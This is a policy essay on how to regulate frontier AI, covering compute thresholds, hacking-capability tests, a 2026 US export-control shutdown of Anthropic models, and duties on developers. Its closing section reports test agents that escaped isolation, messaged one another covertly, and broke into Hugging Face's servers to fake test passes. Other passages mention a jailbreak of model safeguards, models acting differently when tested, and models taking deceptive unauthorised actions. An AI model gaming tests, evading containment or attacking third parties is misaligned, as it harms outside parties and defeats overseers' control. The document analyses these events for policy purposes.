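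The computation that a model performs while answering, which gave o1 much of its ability, is harder to include in a measure of training compute. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so if the 200-billion-parameter model in the example spends a million tokens on one problem, it performs 4 × 10^17 operations. That is about one sixty-millionth of its training compute, and none of it is training. Caputo thought the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover this source of capability. This matters because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

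A legislature could also try to count the computation used to run a model, but most of that happens after release, and customers decide how much to buy, so the developer couldn't know before release whether the law covered its model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, causes a different problem. The small model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities for a fraction of the compute, so counting only the compute used to train the small model understates its abilities. Including the stronger model's training compute would fix this, but it would also classify a modest model that runs on a phone as a "frontier model" if it was distilled from a strong enough one. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation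 cost more than $5 million in computing.

Developers can also build systems out of several models. Five models the size of the one in the example would have taken a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and they might accomplish a great deal together, but none of them crosses the American threshold individually. Caputo pointed out that the EU's Act covers "models" even though systems and agents may be replacing them as significant sources of risk. Adding up the operations for all the models in a system would be a crude fix, because many ordinary products use several models, and combining a translation model with a speech model doesn't make either one more dangerous.

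### Why keep a compute threshold?

There is a good case for legislators to keep the compute threshold, at least as a first filter, despite its many flaws.

A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data before training starts, so it can predict early on whether the law will apply, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. This helps because some precautions, such as those against theft, have to start before there is a model to test.

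Compute is also easy to verify, as Toner and Fist noted, at least for a regulator who can inspect the developer's records. Engineers can settle a dispute about whether a training run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but a dispute about whether a model would "substantially" help a novice build a weapon could last for years.

The high threshold also spares small firms. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, likes the clear, narrow scope of California's law but worries that a fixed threshold will miss powerful new models trained with less compute.

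Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and California has a procedure that could lead to this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. But these are only recommendations, and with efficiency rising sixfold a year, even prompt annual updates would always lag behind.

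A fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models, but lowering it to keep up with them will eventually bring in small developers, which gives up much of what made the threshold attractive. If regulators lowered the threshold at the faster rate for two years to keep covering the same capability, it would catch training runs that cost about $2.8 million instead of $100 million, assuming one dollar per 10^18 operations. Many start-ups and some universities could afford that.

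Compute thresholds work better when they aren't the only way to bring a model under the law. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 operations is enough for a model to be covered, but the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute because of its capabilities or impact. Specialised models can be dangerous in their own fields even if they are small compared with chatbots. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

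### Testing for hacking ability

A law could instead apply whenever a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Companies already use triggers like this in their safety frameworks. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, then unreleased, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

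Somebody has to turn words like "many" and "hardened" into a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has come closest with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into by itself. AISI's earlier networks had a weak path built in for models to find, but the institute explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody planted one in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

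Three OpenAI models attempted the task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

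AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before its release, so a regulator could use a test like this to make a decision before the public gets the model. The test also showed a change that no compute threshold would have shown. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. Even then, it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Less than eight months later, two models were reliably breaking into a much harder network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

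The institute's earlier forecasts had underestimated how quickly AI cyber capabilities would improve. The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can do alone, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, a legislature that sets a compute threshold and reviews it a year later could find that the length of these tasks has increased almost sixfold.

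The Zero Energy result is not a reliable forecast of real attacks. Nobody was defending the network the models attacked, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test also covered only one network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

For a legal trigger, however, models should be tested with their safeguards switched off, because the law has to cover what a thief could do with stolen weights or what a user could do after getting around the safeguards. The definition of a dangerous model in Biden's order likewise applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

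Whether a system counts as dangerous can depend on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category. On AISI's network, the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did. A law that set its threshold at Zero Energy would cover GPT-6 Astra, but a law that set it at one Elite challenge would not. Both tests show that the newer model is much better at hacking, but a legislature can't learn from them how much hacking ability is too much.

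A failure also proves less than a success, because a model that fails to break into a network might have managed it with better tools or more time. AISI plots models' progress on The Last Ones against tokens used, up to 100 million. A law that relied on such a test would have to set a token budget, but attackers wouldn't be bound by it.

Even a good trigger may give regulators little time to act. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal cyber tests, and the institute has since found a smaller gap. It cautions that the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do, a regulator who learns that a closed model is dangerous may have less than six months before a similar model can be downloaded.

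### Dangers that are harder to test

A model's hacking ability is unusually easy to test because a simulated network behaves much like a real one, and a computer can rerun the whole attack for a few hundred dollars. Tests of whether a model can help someone build or use biological weapons have neither advantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one approach, in which novices try to complete simulated versions of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

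Trials like this are slow, and with a realistic number of volunteers they may be inconclusive. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it, the model seems to add 12 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +29. The model might slightly reduce a novice's chances of success or more than double them. A regulator would have to decide what to do with such a result and whether the simulated steps were the ones that stop real attackers.

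The risk of losing control of a model is even harder to assess, because it depends on what the model would do given the opportunity as well as what it can do. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

A related question is how much AI is speeding up AI research, since models that improve their successors could advance faster than humans can oversee them. The research group METR had unusually good access when it studied this question at Anthropic. Even so, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR's researchers saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that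 it could help other developers. A law could give regulators access to the unredacted version, but METR was still uncertain after seeing it.

Some older tests are no longer useful because models do too well on them. METR's test measures how long a task models can complete half the time, and *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, describes it as mostly saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to be reliable. Developers then have to rely more on judgement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the level of precautions Anthropic chose for that model, but argued that its process for choosing was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the model's successor.

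Radar Digital describes Anthropic's proposal for the next step, which combines tests of finished models, measures of how well they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building new systems. Outside evaluators with access to the lab would take part. This approach seems better than relying on any single number, but a single number would make a simpler legal trigger. An official would have to weigh three kinds of evidence, including one that METR found hard to interpret.

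### The incentive not to look

If a bad test result brings a company under a stricter law, the company has a reason not to run the test. It could skip the test, or run a weak version that gives the model few tools and little time. A busy team can also avoid a bad result without lying, by putting off an experiment when a bad result would delay a launch.

Chemicals regulation has had this problem for decades. Under a 1976 US law, a company planning to make a new chemical had to submit the safety data it already had, but generally didn't have to produce more. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data.

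One way to remove the incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities is to regulate any model whose developer cannot rule them out. OpenAI worded its statement about Astra this way, saying it could not rule out the Critical level. Under such a law, a company that hadn't looked would be in the same position as one that had found something. But ruling out dangerous capabilities is difficult. For biological weapons and loss of control, the rule might soon cover nearly every advanced model, including many harmless ones.

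The other way is to make testing compulsory, preferably with outsiders running the tests or at least choosing them. The law should then use some other fact to determine whose models must be tested, one that the company can't avoid learning, such as its training compute or its spending on AI. Compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, but a low enough compute threshold could still determine which developers have to test theirs.

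## What happened when the US began clearing models one by one in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI held back a third at the government's request. The government acted because of one dangerous capability, hacking, though Congress had passed no law for the purpose. In August officials settled on a procedure for later models but declined to publish it.

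### The June executive order

The episode began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic also briefed senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks to discuss the model.

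The White House then spent weeks arguing over how strict its response should be. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that a draft order would have made 90 days of testing mandatory, but the administration scrapped it in May. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is much milder. It tells several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental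 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order's trigger is therefore a capability, with no compute threshold, but the order imposes no duties. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### Eighteen days without Fable

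Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

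The letter followed a report from Amazon. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it names, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

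The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, mainly organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to bring the controls back, but gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

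### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become the "long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

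Officials disagreed in public about whether they were approving anything. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Quartz (2026) reported in July that a White House official had told reporters the administration does not approve releases and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about OpenAI's legal position. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told a House committee that month that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

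On 4 August the White House went through its new framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others but had no plans to publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders know its contents only through people who attended or heard about the briefings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open-weight models.

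A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's own employees have only limited access to it, which would restrict internal deployment too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

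Under this system, a developer has no legal duty to submit its model. If it releases the model without submitting it, it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Was it legal?

Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department inform a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Kessler told the committee that these "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

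Neither fits well. The military-intelligence rule concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from anywhere. A company also probably isn't exporting anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

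Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can distil a model from its answers, so access gives away some of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, disputes this by comparing models with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the machine-readable version does not, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

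### The case for acting fast

The government said little in public about its reasons. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Axios' source said officials stepped in on GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

Officials could have made a better case for the June letter. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by Anthropic's count. An official who hears that someone has got past the safeguards can't tell in an afternoon how serious the breach is. If it is serious, attackers could do irreversible damage, whereas a mistaken pause would deprive customers of the model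 for a while. A pause would also work, because Fable 5 was a closed model.

This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than one of 18 days. On the first evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. The company was judging its own product, but officials could have checked the claim quickly by giving the other models the same prompts. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see what the last week of the shutdown achieved.

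Later tests did support the general worry about hacking. When Britain's AISI tested the models in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, Nolan reports. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had turned off key safeguards and given the models internet access, so the results are weak evidence of what ordinary users could have done with Fable 5.

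### The critics

Some of the president's allies thought the government had gone too far. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against abandoning the previous year's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also uses the label "de facto licensing" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though the executive order disclaims that characterisation. Anthropic needed an actual licence for 18 days. OpenAI never needed one and could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 in June, but it had just seen its biggest rival placed under a licence requirement.

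Members of both parties objected to the lack of a known standard. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking what evidence the department had required and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back. On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration a longer list of questions, which the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published. They asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real, but feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable overnight. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the 12 June order. A single share price is weak evidence of switching, but a business that went 18 days without a model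 it relied on has an obvious reason to keep a substitute.

The lack of public rules also leaves room for favouritism. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress concedes that the export controls may have been legitimate, but argues that the administration's record leaves little reason to trust it. It gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. If something like that happened under the present system, outsiders would have no published criteria to judge the decision by.

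Smaller companies complain that big developers have read the rules and their competitors haven't, as Stan argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The reviews leave out open-weight models, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

### How a statute could limit the power

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that even if the June decision was justified, it relied on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Anthropic, too, said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute. Such a statute might look like the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders are summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It might also look like the draft bill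 that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October and Stanciuc describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | A risk under export law, with no published test for AI models | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
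| Who can block the model | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How a developer can object | It can negotiate or sue | At a fast hearing where the Secretary has the burden of proof, then in court | In court, before any order |
| Other federal routes to a block | Open | Closed for this kind of risk | Closed |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days after a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and what would end it, and Congress would get a copy. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

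These rules might not have prevented the June shutdown. Under the bill, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available, so Amazon's finding wouldn't qualify if Anthropic's tests were right. But a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days, four weeks longer than the whole episode. The notice requirement might have made more difference. Unless the risk was too imminent, the Secretary would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and the company could have trained its classifier while Fable 5 stayed online.

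The bill may also leave a loophole. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter cited military-intelligence uses. A future Secretary could cite the same reason and keep using export controls.

Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. The Commerce Department would have to prepare a detailed case, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the model. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the judge must consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but need not consider the harm of leaving the model available. That seems a serious flaw in a law about emergencies. Courts can act within hours, but a judge weighing classified evidence about hacking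 will probably hesitate if the law requires considering only the harm of a block.

The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they check, which Bullock expects to favour the least demanding evaluators. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone, and the first fear is easy to understand after June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the critics by promising to revise the draft's wording on preemption of state laws, which he called "not precise enough", and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

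### Problems a statute wouldn't solve

Secret standards, the lack of an appeal and doubtful legal authority would have been just as bad if Lutnick had used private letters to regulate Anthropic's practices, such as its hiring or office security, so they are not faults of regulating capabilities. Congress could fix most of them by passing a law.

Other difficulties would remain, because they come from judging a model by what it can do. The danger Fable 5 posed depended on its safeguards and on what people could already do with other models. Both can change after officials clear a model, and a new jailbreak can reopen the question of how dangerous it is. Anthropic says no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

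The company has started drafting a scale for such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if weaker models can do the same. Lawmakers could write a scale like this into law, though officials would still have to apply it in a hurry and with incomplete evidence. Some secrecy would probably remain, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and the details of a hacking test might help attackers.

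The episode also shows an advantage of targeting capabilities. Officials singled out two models for one ability and left every other Anthropic model available, without having to wait for a training run to cross a compute threshold or for a company to break a rule.

But the government accepted terms that went beyond a change to one model. Between 12 June and 1 July, Anthropic put a better classifier in front of the underlying model but left the model itself unchanged. The rest of its offer concerned its own conduct, including early access to future models for government testers, staff to work alongside them, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

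## What would it mean to regulate the developer instead?

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to provide the Commerce Department with staff to work alongside government testers, and to report serious jailbreaks promptly. Both promises would apply just as well to the company's next model. A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed making duties of that kind the core of frontier AI law. Under their proposal, the law would cover a company because of a characteristic of the company itself, and would address the risks of all its activities together.

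Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep model-based and use-based rules, but in a smaller role. Their proposal leaves narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other laws. They describe their ideas as exploratory and admit that they may disagree with each other about how strict the duties should be.

### The $1 billion line

Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research means work on advanced models trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical human. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

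The figure is illustrative. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball 2025), sets its threshold at $1 billion in spending over the preceding 36 months. A developer that spends $400 million a year would cross that threshold in its third year but would never cross the Carnegie paper's threshold.

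The draft statute is slower in another way, because it counts only past spending. A newly covered developer would have to publish its safety framework within 120 days of the spending first appearing in its audited accounts. If a company crossed the spending threshold in January and its auditors finished the year's accounts the following March, it could wait until July to publish, about 18 months after crossing. The "plans to spend" clause in the Carnegie wording avoids most of this delay.

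Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold to a compute threshold because the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can follow it. They note that a compute threshold can miss models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1 that probably took less than 10^26 operations to train yet could outperform many frontier models at coding and maths. A spending threshold would cover OpenAI however little compute each of its models took.

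But a spending threshold also depends on frontier AI staying expensive. Caputo pointed out that costly scaling concentrated frontier AI in a few places and made it easy for regulators to track. If a start-up could build a dangerous model for $50 million, the spending threshold would miss it, just as a fixed compute threshold would.

The sample wording still depends partly on defining models, because someone has to decide which of a company's engineers work on "advanced" models and which improve ordinary products. That decision hardly matters for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but one that spends $1.1 billion could escape the law by reclassifying a tenth of its budget.

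a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* favours revenue over training cost or compute as the trigger for regulation, and regulating use over regulating development. The firm invests in start-ups, which can spend a lot of their investors' money before they have any revenue. Revenue is the worse measure for safety, because a laboratory with billions in funding and no product could develop very dangerous models without being covered by the law.

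The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and keep the definition current. That would track the danger more closely, but it would again give companies a reason to avoid testing for capabilities that would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers partly for that reason, though they would cautiously consider one for a developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities.

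### Duties from disclosure to inspection

A law with this trigger could demand a little or a lot of developers. As a light requirement, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers disclose how they handle their riskiest activities, such as training, safety testing, screening for insider threats and using powerful models internally. Stricter laws could require written procedures for managing risk, or go further and require an internal structure to enforce them. For example, an independent safety auditor might have to take part in especially risky decisions.

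Nuclear regulation is an example of the strict end of this approach. A nuclear plant in the United States needs an operating licence for its particular site, government inspectors watch it continuously, and its staff need security clearances and formal training. Regulating AI developers could therefore be much harsher than licensing each release, if a government required a company to hold a licence to operate at all.

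Ball's own proposals fall well short of that. The draft statute would make large developers publish a safety framework, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the requirement. The framework would have to explain who authorises training runs, how the company separates the people who evaluate models from the people who sell them, and how its board learns about risks. It would also have to cover dangers from the company's own use of its models.

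Ball repeated the main idea in 2026. In March he argued that oversight of AI labs should resemble banking regulation and apply to entities, not products, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026). The newsletter SmarterX describes an essay from June, after the president's executive order, in which Ball proposed that government-certified independent auditors check each lab against its own safety framework. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes. OpenAI would be among the first companies covered by such a law, so Ball now has a personal stake in how strict it is.

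### Why look beyond the model?

The argument for company-wide duties starts with risks that aren't properties of any model, and that a safety test of the company's latest model therefore wouldn't detect. Suppose a developer discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, and a foreign government steals the method. That government could then build powerful models without access to any of the developer's. An employee might also sabotage a laboratory's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such sabotage.

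To regulate dangerous algorithms directly, a legislature would have to describe them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the description might itself reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. A general duty on developers to protect research secrets avoids that problem.

Another reason to regulate the developer is that some risks may arise before a model is released. If a model develops a tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so during training, when its abilities and behaviour are hardest to measure. The developer may also use the model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. The risk depends partly on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff in charge and the other software the model can control.

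Models can also be more dangerous in combination. One of the paper's examples is a developer that has a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Neither poses much danger alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A misaligned model could also do lasting damage if its developer uses it to monitor the company's security or to train other models. Withdrawing it would not repair the models it had helped train.

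The last step is to decide when a developer has to report. Many laws require a report for each new model, but developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust the models they have. Treating every small change as a new model would require far too many reports, while counting only complete rebuilds would let a company make large changes without reporting them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each developer report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying. The developer would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and how it had looked for them. It would also report between the regular reports if it made a decision likely to cause a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

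This only partly solves the problem. A company would have much the same difficulty judging whether a decision is "major" as judging whether a model is new. But if it wrongly decides not to report a change immediately, the change should still appear in the next regular report. Under a rule that applies only to new models, it might never appear.

These are mostly arguments about duties, and a law with a compute threshold could require the same reports and the same protection of secrets.

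### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and then wrote the main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

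OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

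The counts are approximate. METR had so much material that it relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse most of it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The two organisations agree on the main events.

A licence needed only for release would not have covered this attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and released it the day after the prototype's agents set up their message board.

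OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software server, and they shut it down. The leaders handling the incident still didn't understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI didn't notice the later activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

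This is good evidence for regulating a developer's practices. A rule could require staff to report every containment failure to someone with the power to stop the test, and forbid restarting it until the company understands the cause. The rule would apply to any model, including one the company doesn't plan to release. It might still have failed here, since the people on call investigated the June alert and misjudged its severity. An outside inspector with the same information might have made the same mistake.

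The wording of such a rule matters too. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that only the clause on serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the break-in.

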